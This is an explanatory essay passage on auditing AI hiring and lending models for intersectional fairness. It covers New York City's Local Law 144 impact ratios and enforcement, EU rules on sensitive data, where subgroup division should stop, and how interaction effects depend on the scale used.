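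The rule's worked example contains an arithmetic error that shows why auditors should check the tables against each other. The race table gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, but the combined table gives 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. These figures are inconsistent because a group's rate has to lie between those of its subgroups. The combined table's counts give a rate of 43.5% and an impact ratio of 0.84, not the printed 0.97.

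### Which groups can an auditor leave out?

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the reason for the omission, the group's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

The cut-off is based on a group's share of the data, even though the precision of its measured selection rate depends on how many people are in the group. The table assumes that the tool's true selection rate is 50% for every group.

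| Applicants in the audit | People in the group | Share | Impact ratio | Range containing about 95% of measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% | Optional | 42% to 58% |
| 400 | 8 | 2.0% | Required | 15% to 85% |

The auditor can drop the group of 150, whose result is usable, but must keep the group of eight, whose result is not. Against a large group selected at exactly 50%, the group of eight has a 36% chance of an impact ratio below 0.8 through luck alone, compared with under 1% for the group of 150. A minimum number of people would be a better test than a minimum share.

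A small group can also distort the other groups' impact ratios, because each ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (2.4%). Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had also done so, their rate would have been 100%, and the other 13 subgroups would all have had impact ratios below 0.8.

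### The four-fifths rule

Under the *four-fifths rule* (the 80% rule mentioned earlier), US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Local Law 144 requires auditors to publish the ratios but doesn't require employers to meet any threshold.

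The rule uses a ratio, although Ferrara and colleagues describe it as a maximum difference of 0.2. Ratios and differences can give very different results when selection rates are low, as the earlier comparison showed.

In small groups, a fixed ratio produces both false alarms and misses. Suppose a tool selects exactly 10% of a large comparison group. The second column below assumes the smaller group's true selection rate is also 10%, and the third assumes it is 5%.

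| People in the smaller group | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 26% |
| 100 | 21% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Under 0.1% |

With 20 people, the result depends on whether the tool selects one person or two. The rule can also miss well-supported disparities in large groups. If a tool selects 50% of one group of 5,000 people and 42% of another group of the same size, the ratio is 0.84, which passes. But the tool selects 400 fewer people from the second group, and the gap is about eight standard errors.

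Comparing many subgroups with the highest one makes false alarms even more likely. If a tool selects half of everyone and each of the 14 subgroups has 20 people, the highest subgroup rate will typically be about 69% by chance. Any subgroup below about 55% would then fail, including one at the true rate of 50%. The 1978 guidelines allow for some of this, since a large gap based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact if it isn't statistically significant. The significance tests described earlier are a better basis for a decision than the ratio alone.

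### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Some are probably due to chance, for the reasons above, so the figure doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

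Under the 2% rule, auditors often left out the ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander people and for American Indian or Alaska Native people. Auditors also disagreed about which group's rate to divide by. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. One auditor apparently excluded groups below 2% when choosing the highest rate but still reported a ratio for one of them.

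Missing data is a more serious problem. Auditors leave applicants out of the calculations if their race or sex is unknown, and 83% of the audits had some such applicants. Several had more of them than applicants with known details. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits on each group's selection rate. If x people have unknown details, the limits are

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x).

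In the city's first example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and another 250 people were of unknown sex or race/ethnicity. If all 250 belonged to this group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 3% to 96%, depending on how many of them the tool selected. For the 412 white men, the same calculation gives 32% to 70%.

Across the real audits, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed the missing people had the same mix of identities as everyone else. They recommend that auditors also report selection rates for people who didn't disclose their details, which would narrow the limits.

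Some audits used data that could reveal little about the tool. The rule lets employers pool their records with those of other companies that use the same product, so a published audit may contain few or none of the employer's own applicants. It also permits artificial test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase it doesn't define. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, which tends to make any tool look fair.

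### Who complies, and who checks?

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found only 18 with posted audits and 13 with posted notices. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore say that a tool's score is one of several equal factors and publish nothing. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime.

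Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of the city department that enforces the law, told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the work and had received few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

Complaints may have been few partly because they were hard to make. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 were already known to have published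 audits, so the comparison provides no evidence about employers that published none.

The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for a consultancy that conducts these audits. But the department declined to look proactively for violations or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified. If it maintains that position, employers that publish nothing will face little risk unless somebody complains.

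That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November briefing, reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

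### Federal retreat and state rules

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice excludes one group more than others without a good business reason. Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 made it a low priority for them, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close its remaining disparate-impact cases. Workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

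States have moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for those decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). New York State has amended its human rights law to address practices with a discriminatory effect. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that New York City doesn't require employers to act on a bad audit result. An employer that ignores a bad result could still face a claim under state law, and the published ratios might serve as evidence.

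### When may European developers use sensitive data?

An auditor in the European Union may struggle to get the data for a table like New York's. EU data protection law prohibits processing information about ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so a company can compare older and younger women fairly easily, but it needs an exception to compare Black and white women.

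The EU's AI Act created such a basis in Article 10(5). As first adopted, it let developers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, process sensitive data when this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The developer had to:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit reuse, secure the data and restrict who could see it;
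- keep it from other parties;
- delete it once the bias was corrected or the retention period ended;
- record why the processing was necessary.

These conditions protect people in small subgroups, who are the easiest to identify, but deleting the data makes an audit harder to repeat. The article also didn't cover companies that only use a system, so a bank that bought a credit model could not rely on the article when checking the model on its own customers.

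The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, began as a European Commission proposal to widen this permission. The Commission wanted to extend it to companies that use AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk. It also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary", which the EU's data protection authorities opposed. Anyone relying on the permission should check the conditions in the adopted text rather than the proposal. Both versions allow a company to use sensitive data but don't oblige anyone to supply it.

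### Does the law now recognise intersectional discrimination?

American courts have partly moved away from the trial judge's reasoning in *DeGraffenreid*, as in the *Jefferies* ruling. Gerchick and colleagues note that many anti-discrimination laws still don't explicitly protect people at intersections, though some newer ones do. For example, California amended its civil rights laws in 2024 to cover combinations of protected characteristics.

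In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's highest court took a position close to the *DeGraffenreid* judge's. David Parris's pension scheme would pay his partner a survivor's pension only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before Parris turned 60. Irish law did not allow same-sex couples to do either before then. The court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or by age, and held that the two grounds combined could not establish discrimination if neither did so alone.

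The 2023 Pay Transparency Directive takes a different approach for pay. It defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, such as ethnicity, disability or age. Member states had until June 2026 to put the directive into national law. Because the definition always includes sex, it would not cover a disabled Black man whose claim rested only on race and disability. The definition also doesn't oblige employers to collect data on any ground other than sex. A Black woman can claim that her employer underpays her because of both race and sex, but the employer may have no pay data by race that she could use as proof.

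## Where should the division into groups stop?

An auditor who checks a model's results for Black women could then check Black women over 60, then disabled Black women over 60, and so on until each group contains one person. Philosophers call this a *regress*. The invented lender has 40 Black women among its applicants, and only six more yes-or-no attributes would create 64 possible subgroups, more than the number of women.

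Comparing selection rates is pointless when each group contains only one person, because every rate is either 0% or 100%, and any model that approves some people and refuses others has the largest possible gap. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, adds that a rule requiring equal chances for every individual no longer mentions race or sex, so it is unclear how it would help women of colour in particular.

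The regress can also be used against people who have suffered discrimination. Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, imagine twelve Asian American women who sue together over racist sexual harassment. If every difference in identity changes the nature of discrimination, the defendants can reply that a middle-class woman of Vietnamese heritage and a working-class woman of Chinese heritage did not suffer the same wrong. Taken far enough, that argument would leave no protected groups, and each woman would have to sue alone. This is the opposite of what the *DeGraffenreid* judge feared, which was that combining categories would create too many protected groups.

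### A group made of the model's mistakes

Any fairness standard has to limit which groups count because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, an imperfect classifier is always unfair to the group of people it misclassified, such as the 100 creditworthy applicants the lending model refuses. They liken defining a group this way to overfitting. The group matches the errors in one dataset perfectly, but nobody can tell whether a new applicant belongs to it until the lender has made the mistake. Whether an applicant is a Black woman doesn't depend on the lender's decision, so an auditor can check on new applicants whether the model treats Black women badly.

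Some fairness rules protect each individual. Kearns and colleagues note that one of them amounts to equalising false positive rates across groups of one person, where a person's "rate" is the chance that a partly random model wrongly accepts them. The researchers who proposed this rule had to make assumptions about how true outcomes arise, which group measures don't require.

### Five stopping rules and one hiring model

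Kong gives a useful example for comparing the possible limits. A company trains a model on 25 years of applications to predict which applicants will stay at least four years and win a promotion. The company rarely promoted Asian women, so the model learns to avoid them. It also learns to avoid Asian men who are US citizens with degrees from West Coast universities, because few of them happened to succeed at the company. Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees did well.

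Suppose the company tests the model on 2,000 new applicants, and the model selects 20% of them. It selects 20 of 200 Asian women, 3 of 60 men in the West Coast group and none of 5 Asian non-binary applicants, whom the application form records as men or women. The table shows which of these groups an auditor would check under each of five rules.

| Check a group if… | Asian women | West Coast group | Asian non-binary applicants |
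|---|---|---|---|
| the law protects its attributes | Yes | No | Depends on the place and year |
| it has a history of oppression | Yes | Only as Asian people | Yes |
| it is large enough to measure | Yes | Yes | No |
| an algorithm can find it in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| the people affected name it | Probably | Probably not | Probably |

One option is to stop at the categories that the law protects. A company can't easily tailor a public list to suit its own results. But legal lists change slowly, and Kong points out that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent. The list also doesn't settle how many attributes to combine. Gasdaglis and Madva list eight categories in US federal law, which would give 256 combinations even if each had only two values. They combine attributes as far as Canadian-born, Black, Muslim, pregnant women over 40. A simpler combination,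 Muslims over 40, could easily face discrimination, for example from a chief executive who believed that older Muslims would not fit in but younger Muslims and older Christians would.

*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) criticizes fairness papers that take their groups and thresholds directly from discrimination law. Those papers often cite Crenshaw, who argued that this law had failed Black women.

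**A history of oppression.** In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) argue for a narrow definition of unfairness for each problem, supported by that problem's history. For instance, a Southern college that discriminated against Black students until the 1970s should use a different admissions model from a historically Black college.

History is a good guide to which groups to check, but it doesn't always predict which will do worst. In an experiment that Gasdaglis and Madva describe, participants recommended lower starting salaries for a straight Black man and a gay white man than for a straight white man, but not for a gay Black man. This rule would also give an auditor no reason to check the West Coast group. If that group's poor record was a coincidence, the model is wrong about these men, which is reason enough to correct the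 model.

One option is to stop at groups large enough to measure. If the model selected everyone at the same 20% rate, it would have only about a 0.1% chance of selecting three or fewer of the 60 West Coast men, but about a 33% chance of selecting none of the five non-binary applicants. A size rule would therefore keep the West Coast men, whose low selection rate may be a historical accident, and drop the non-binary applicants, who are more likely to face prejudice.

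Kong calls this another form of gerrymandering, because a group's oppression may be the reason it is scarce in the data. Wu and colleagues describe the opposite difficulty, which is that each additional group adds a constraint on the model, and with a thousand groups there may be no model that satisfies every constraint.

**Groups an algorithm can identify.** An algorithm can search far more combinations of attributes than a person could, but it can only use attributes that someone recorded. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of airport body scanners, whose operators have to press a button for male or female. Costanza-Chock, who is non-binary, expects an alarm whichever button the operator presses. Comparing false alarms for men and women would not reveal this, because the system has no third category. A search also doesn't show which of its findings matter, and among a thousand groups,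 a result like the West Coast group's could easily arise by chance.

**Groups named by the people affected.** Ovalle and colleagues recommend designing systems together with the groups that AI has harmed, instead of relying on preconceptions about those groups. The non-binary applicants could have told the company about the missing option before it collected any data. But people can name only the patterns they see, and a rejected man in the West Coast group cannot know who else the model rejected. Consultation also tends to favour groups that already have organisations to speak for them.

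Since each rule misses someone, a team would do better to combine them. It could use history and consultation to choose groups to report on regardless of size, then search for disparities that nobody expected.

Gasdaglis and Madva defend leaving the list open on philosophical grounds. They treat intersectionality as a *regulative ideal* (a principle that guides inquiry) rather than a general theory of what groups exist. They argue that researchers should act as if any category might change the significance of any other, and use evidence to decide which divisions help to reveal and resist injustice. This avoids the regress because nobody has to claim that every possible division matters, but it gives an auditor with a limited budget no rule for when to stop looking.

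### Is a model fair once the rates are equal?

Kong also rejects most of these methods' assumption that a model is fair to women of colour if some statistic is equal across subgroups. Kong argues that intersectionality is mainly about the structures that produce disadvantage, such as racism and sexism, and only secondarily about categories such as race and sex.

Face recognition software makes more errors on Black women partly because they appear in few training images. Kong traces that shortage to the people who collect the images, to engineering teams with few Black women, and to a labour market in which poorly paid workers risk a ban if they don't follow instructions. Dividing the test set into smaller groups reveals the errors but doesn't change those causes.

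In another of Kong's examples, 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy department that uses an algorithm to admit graduate students. Admitting a third of each group would mean taking ten white men and one Black woman. By one 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate in the United States, and Kong thinks a fair algorithm might need to admit two or all three of the Black women who applied.

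This is a strong argument against defining fairness as equal selection rates. It is a weaker argument against measuring rates, since the proposed remedy is a different set of rates. The remedy would also face legal limits. Wu and colleagues note that US law generally requires any racial distinction to be narrowly tailored and allows it only after race-neutral options have run out.

Comparing rates between groups doesn't capture some harms. Kong cites Safiya Noble's finding that a Google search for "black girls" once returned mostly pornography. Parity would not solve that problem, since a search engine that returned pornography for girls of every race would satisfy it.

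Kong distinguishes *weak fairness* (removing bias from an algorithm) from *strong fairness* (using algorithms to make society fairer). For example, a tool that predicts reoffending could be used to get people help with poverty or addiction instead of lengthening their sentences. Kong accepts that computer scientists can't end oppression alone, and that equalising results across subgroups is a step forward.

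### How fairness papers use the idea

Ovalle and colleagues examined whether researchers engage with the broader meaning of intersectionality. They reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and checked each for six themes from a book by the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge.

| Theme | Share of papers that address it |
|---|---|
| Complexity, such as considering many groups | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
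| Social justice | 83% |
| Relationships between groups, institutions and technology | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Power | 53% |

The reviewers used a lenient standard for these figures, counting a paper as addressing a theme if it answered just one of their three or four questions on it. When they required three answers, the share addressing relationships fell from 60% to 7%. Power came up in 14 of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality but only 2 of the other 8. One paper implemented intersectional fairness by joining the ethnicity and marital status columns into a variable called "EthnicMarital".

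Ovalle and colleagues found the papers for their review through a single search phrase, and the scores for 19 of them may rest on one reader's judgement. The review is still good evidence that papers commonly introduce intersectionality as an account of power and then use it to mean a larger number of groups. They also complain that many papers discuss the power of AI systems but not the power of the people who build them and choose their goals.

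### Is this a dispute about a word?

Researchers who measure subgroups can reply that finding a harm and explaining it are separate tasks. Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates that didn't explain why face classifiers failed darker-skinned women, but the companies released better versions soon afterward. Wang and colleagues call the three problems they study "necessary (albeit not sufficient!)" considerations, and accept that quantitative work will always be limited because it treats members of a group as alike. Himmelreich and colleagues likewise say that intersectional fairness probably requires more than estimating a model's properties.

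The critics concede almost as much. Ovalle and colleagues write that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright". Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call the measurements, and "subgroup fairness" is the more accurate name for most of them. Changing the name wouldn't satisfy everyone, though, because Wang and colleagues object to papers that avoid the word "intersectionality".

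A substantive disagreement remains about what should happen when a model passes every subgroup check. If a face recognition system became equally accurate for everyone but police used it mostly in Black neighbourhoods, a subgroup audit would find nothing wrong with the software. On Kong's account, the system could still be unfair, and greater accuracy might even help police target those neighbourhoods. Deciding whether it is unfair requires evidence about how police use it, which no test set contains.

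### Does an intersectional harm have to be an interaction?

A narrower dispute concerns whether harm counts as intersectional only if it differs from the sum of its parts. Kanubala and Valera define the *interaction* in a two-by-two table as

Black women's rate − white women's rate − Black men's rate + white men's rate.

For true positive rates in the lending example, this is 50 − 83 − 87.5 + 77, or −43.5 percentage points. They reserve the term "intersectional discrimination" for cases like this one, where race alone and sex alone make no overall difference. If separate effects are also present, they call the discrimination "compounded". Crenshaw's usage is broader and covers both cases.

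Kanubala and Valera simulated datasets of 10,000 loan applicants with known kinds of discrimination to test existing fairness measures. The scores rose whether the researchers strengthened the separate effects of race and sex or only the interaction, so a high score doesn't show which kind of discrimination is present. Kanubala and Valera also report that the measures respond more strongly to separate effects, but that may depend on the effect strengths they chose. In their simulation, separate effects directly disadvantage three-quarters of applicants and the interaction only a quarter.

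An interaction can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of white men, 20% of white women, 30% of Black men and 40% of Black women. The table shows what the refusal rate for Black women would be, given the other three rates, if there were no interaction.

| Method of combining the two effects | Predicted refusal rate | Black women's actual rate of 40% is |
|---|---|---|
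| Add percentage points (10 + 10 + 20) | 40% | as predicted |
| Multiply refusal rates (10% × 2 × 3) | 60% | better than predicted |
| Multiply the odds of refusal, as logistic regression does | 49% | better than predicted |
| Multiply approval rates (90% × 80/90 × 70/90 = 62%) | 38% | slightly worse than predicted |

The same four rates can therefore show no interaction, a favourable one or a harmful one, depending on the scale. An auditor who reports an interaction should name the scale and give all four rates.

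Some philosophers avoid part of this difficulty by interpreting intersectional claims as causal. They draw a diagram of which factors affect which, then derive predictions they can test against data. For example, one claim might be that a lender's staff penalize Black women for their race but not Black men. If the lender refused 10% of men of either race, 20% of white women and 40% of Black women, all four methods would show an interaction, because race makes no difference to men's refusal rate on any scale.

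These causal claims face the same objection as counterfactual examples: race can't be changed in isolation. Résumé audits avoid this problem by changing only a name, but they measure only reactions to the name.

Testing these claims also takes a lot of data. With four groups of equal size and similar rates, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gap between men and women, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the gap takes four times as many people. In *The Emergence of Intersectional Disadvantage*, O'Connor, Bright and Bruner point to the sample sizes required and propose simulations as another way to study how such disadvantages arise.

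A causal claim about an intersection of identities can be true even if the separate effects of each identity on the measured rates simply add up. Gasdaglis and Madva repeat Crenshaw's example of undocumented women who don't report domestic violence because the police might have them deported. Neither undocumented men nor women with legal status face that combination of threats, regardless of how their reporting rates compare.

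An interaction does not always mean extra harm for the most disadvantaged group. In US wage figures for 2013 that Gasdaglis and Madva reproduce, white women earned 78% as much as white men, and Black men earned 75%. Adding those two gaps predicts 53% for Black women, and multiplying the ratios predicts 59%. Black women actually earned 64%, which is more than either prediction but still the lowest of the four groups.
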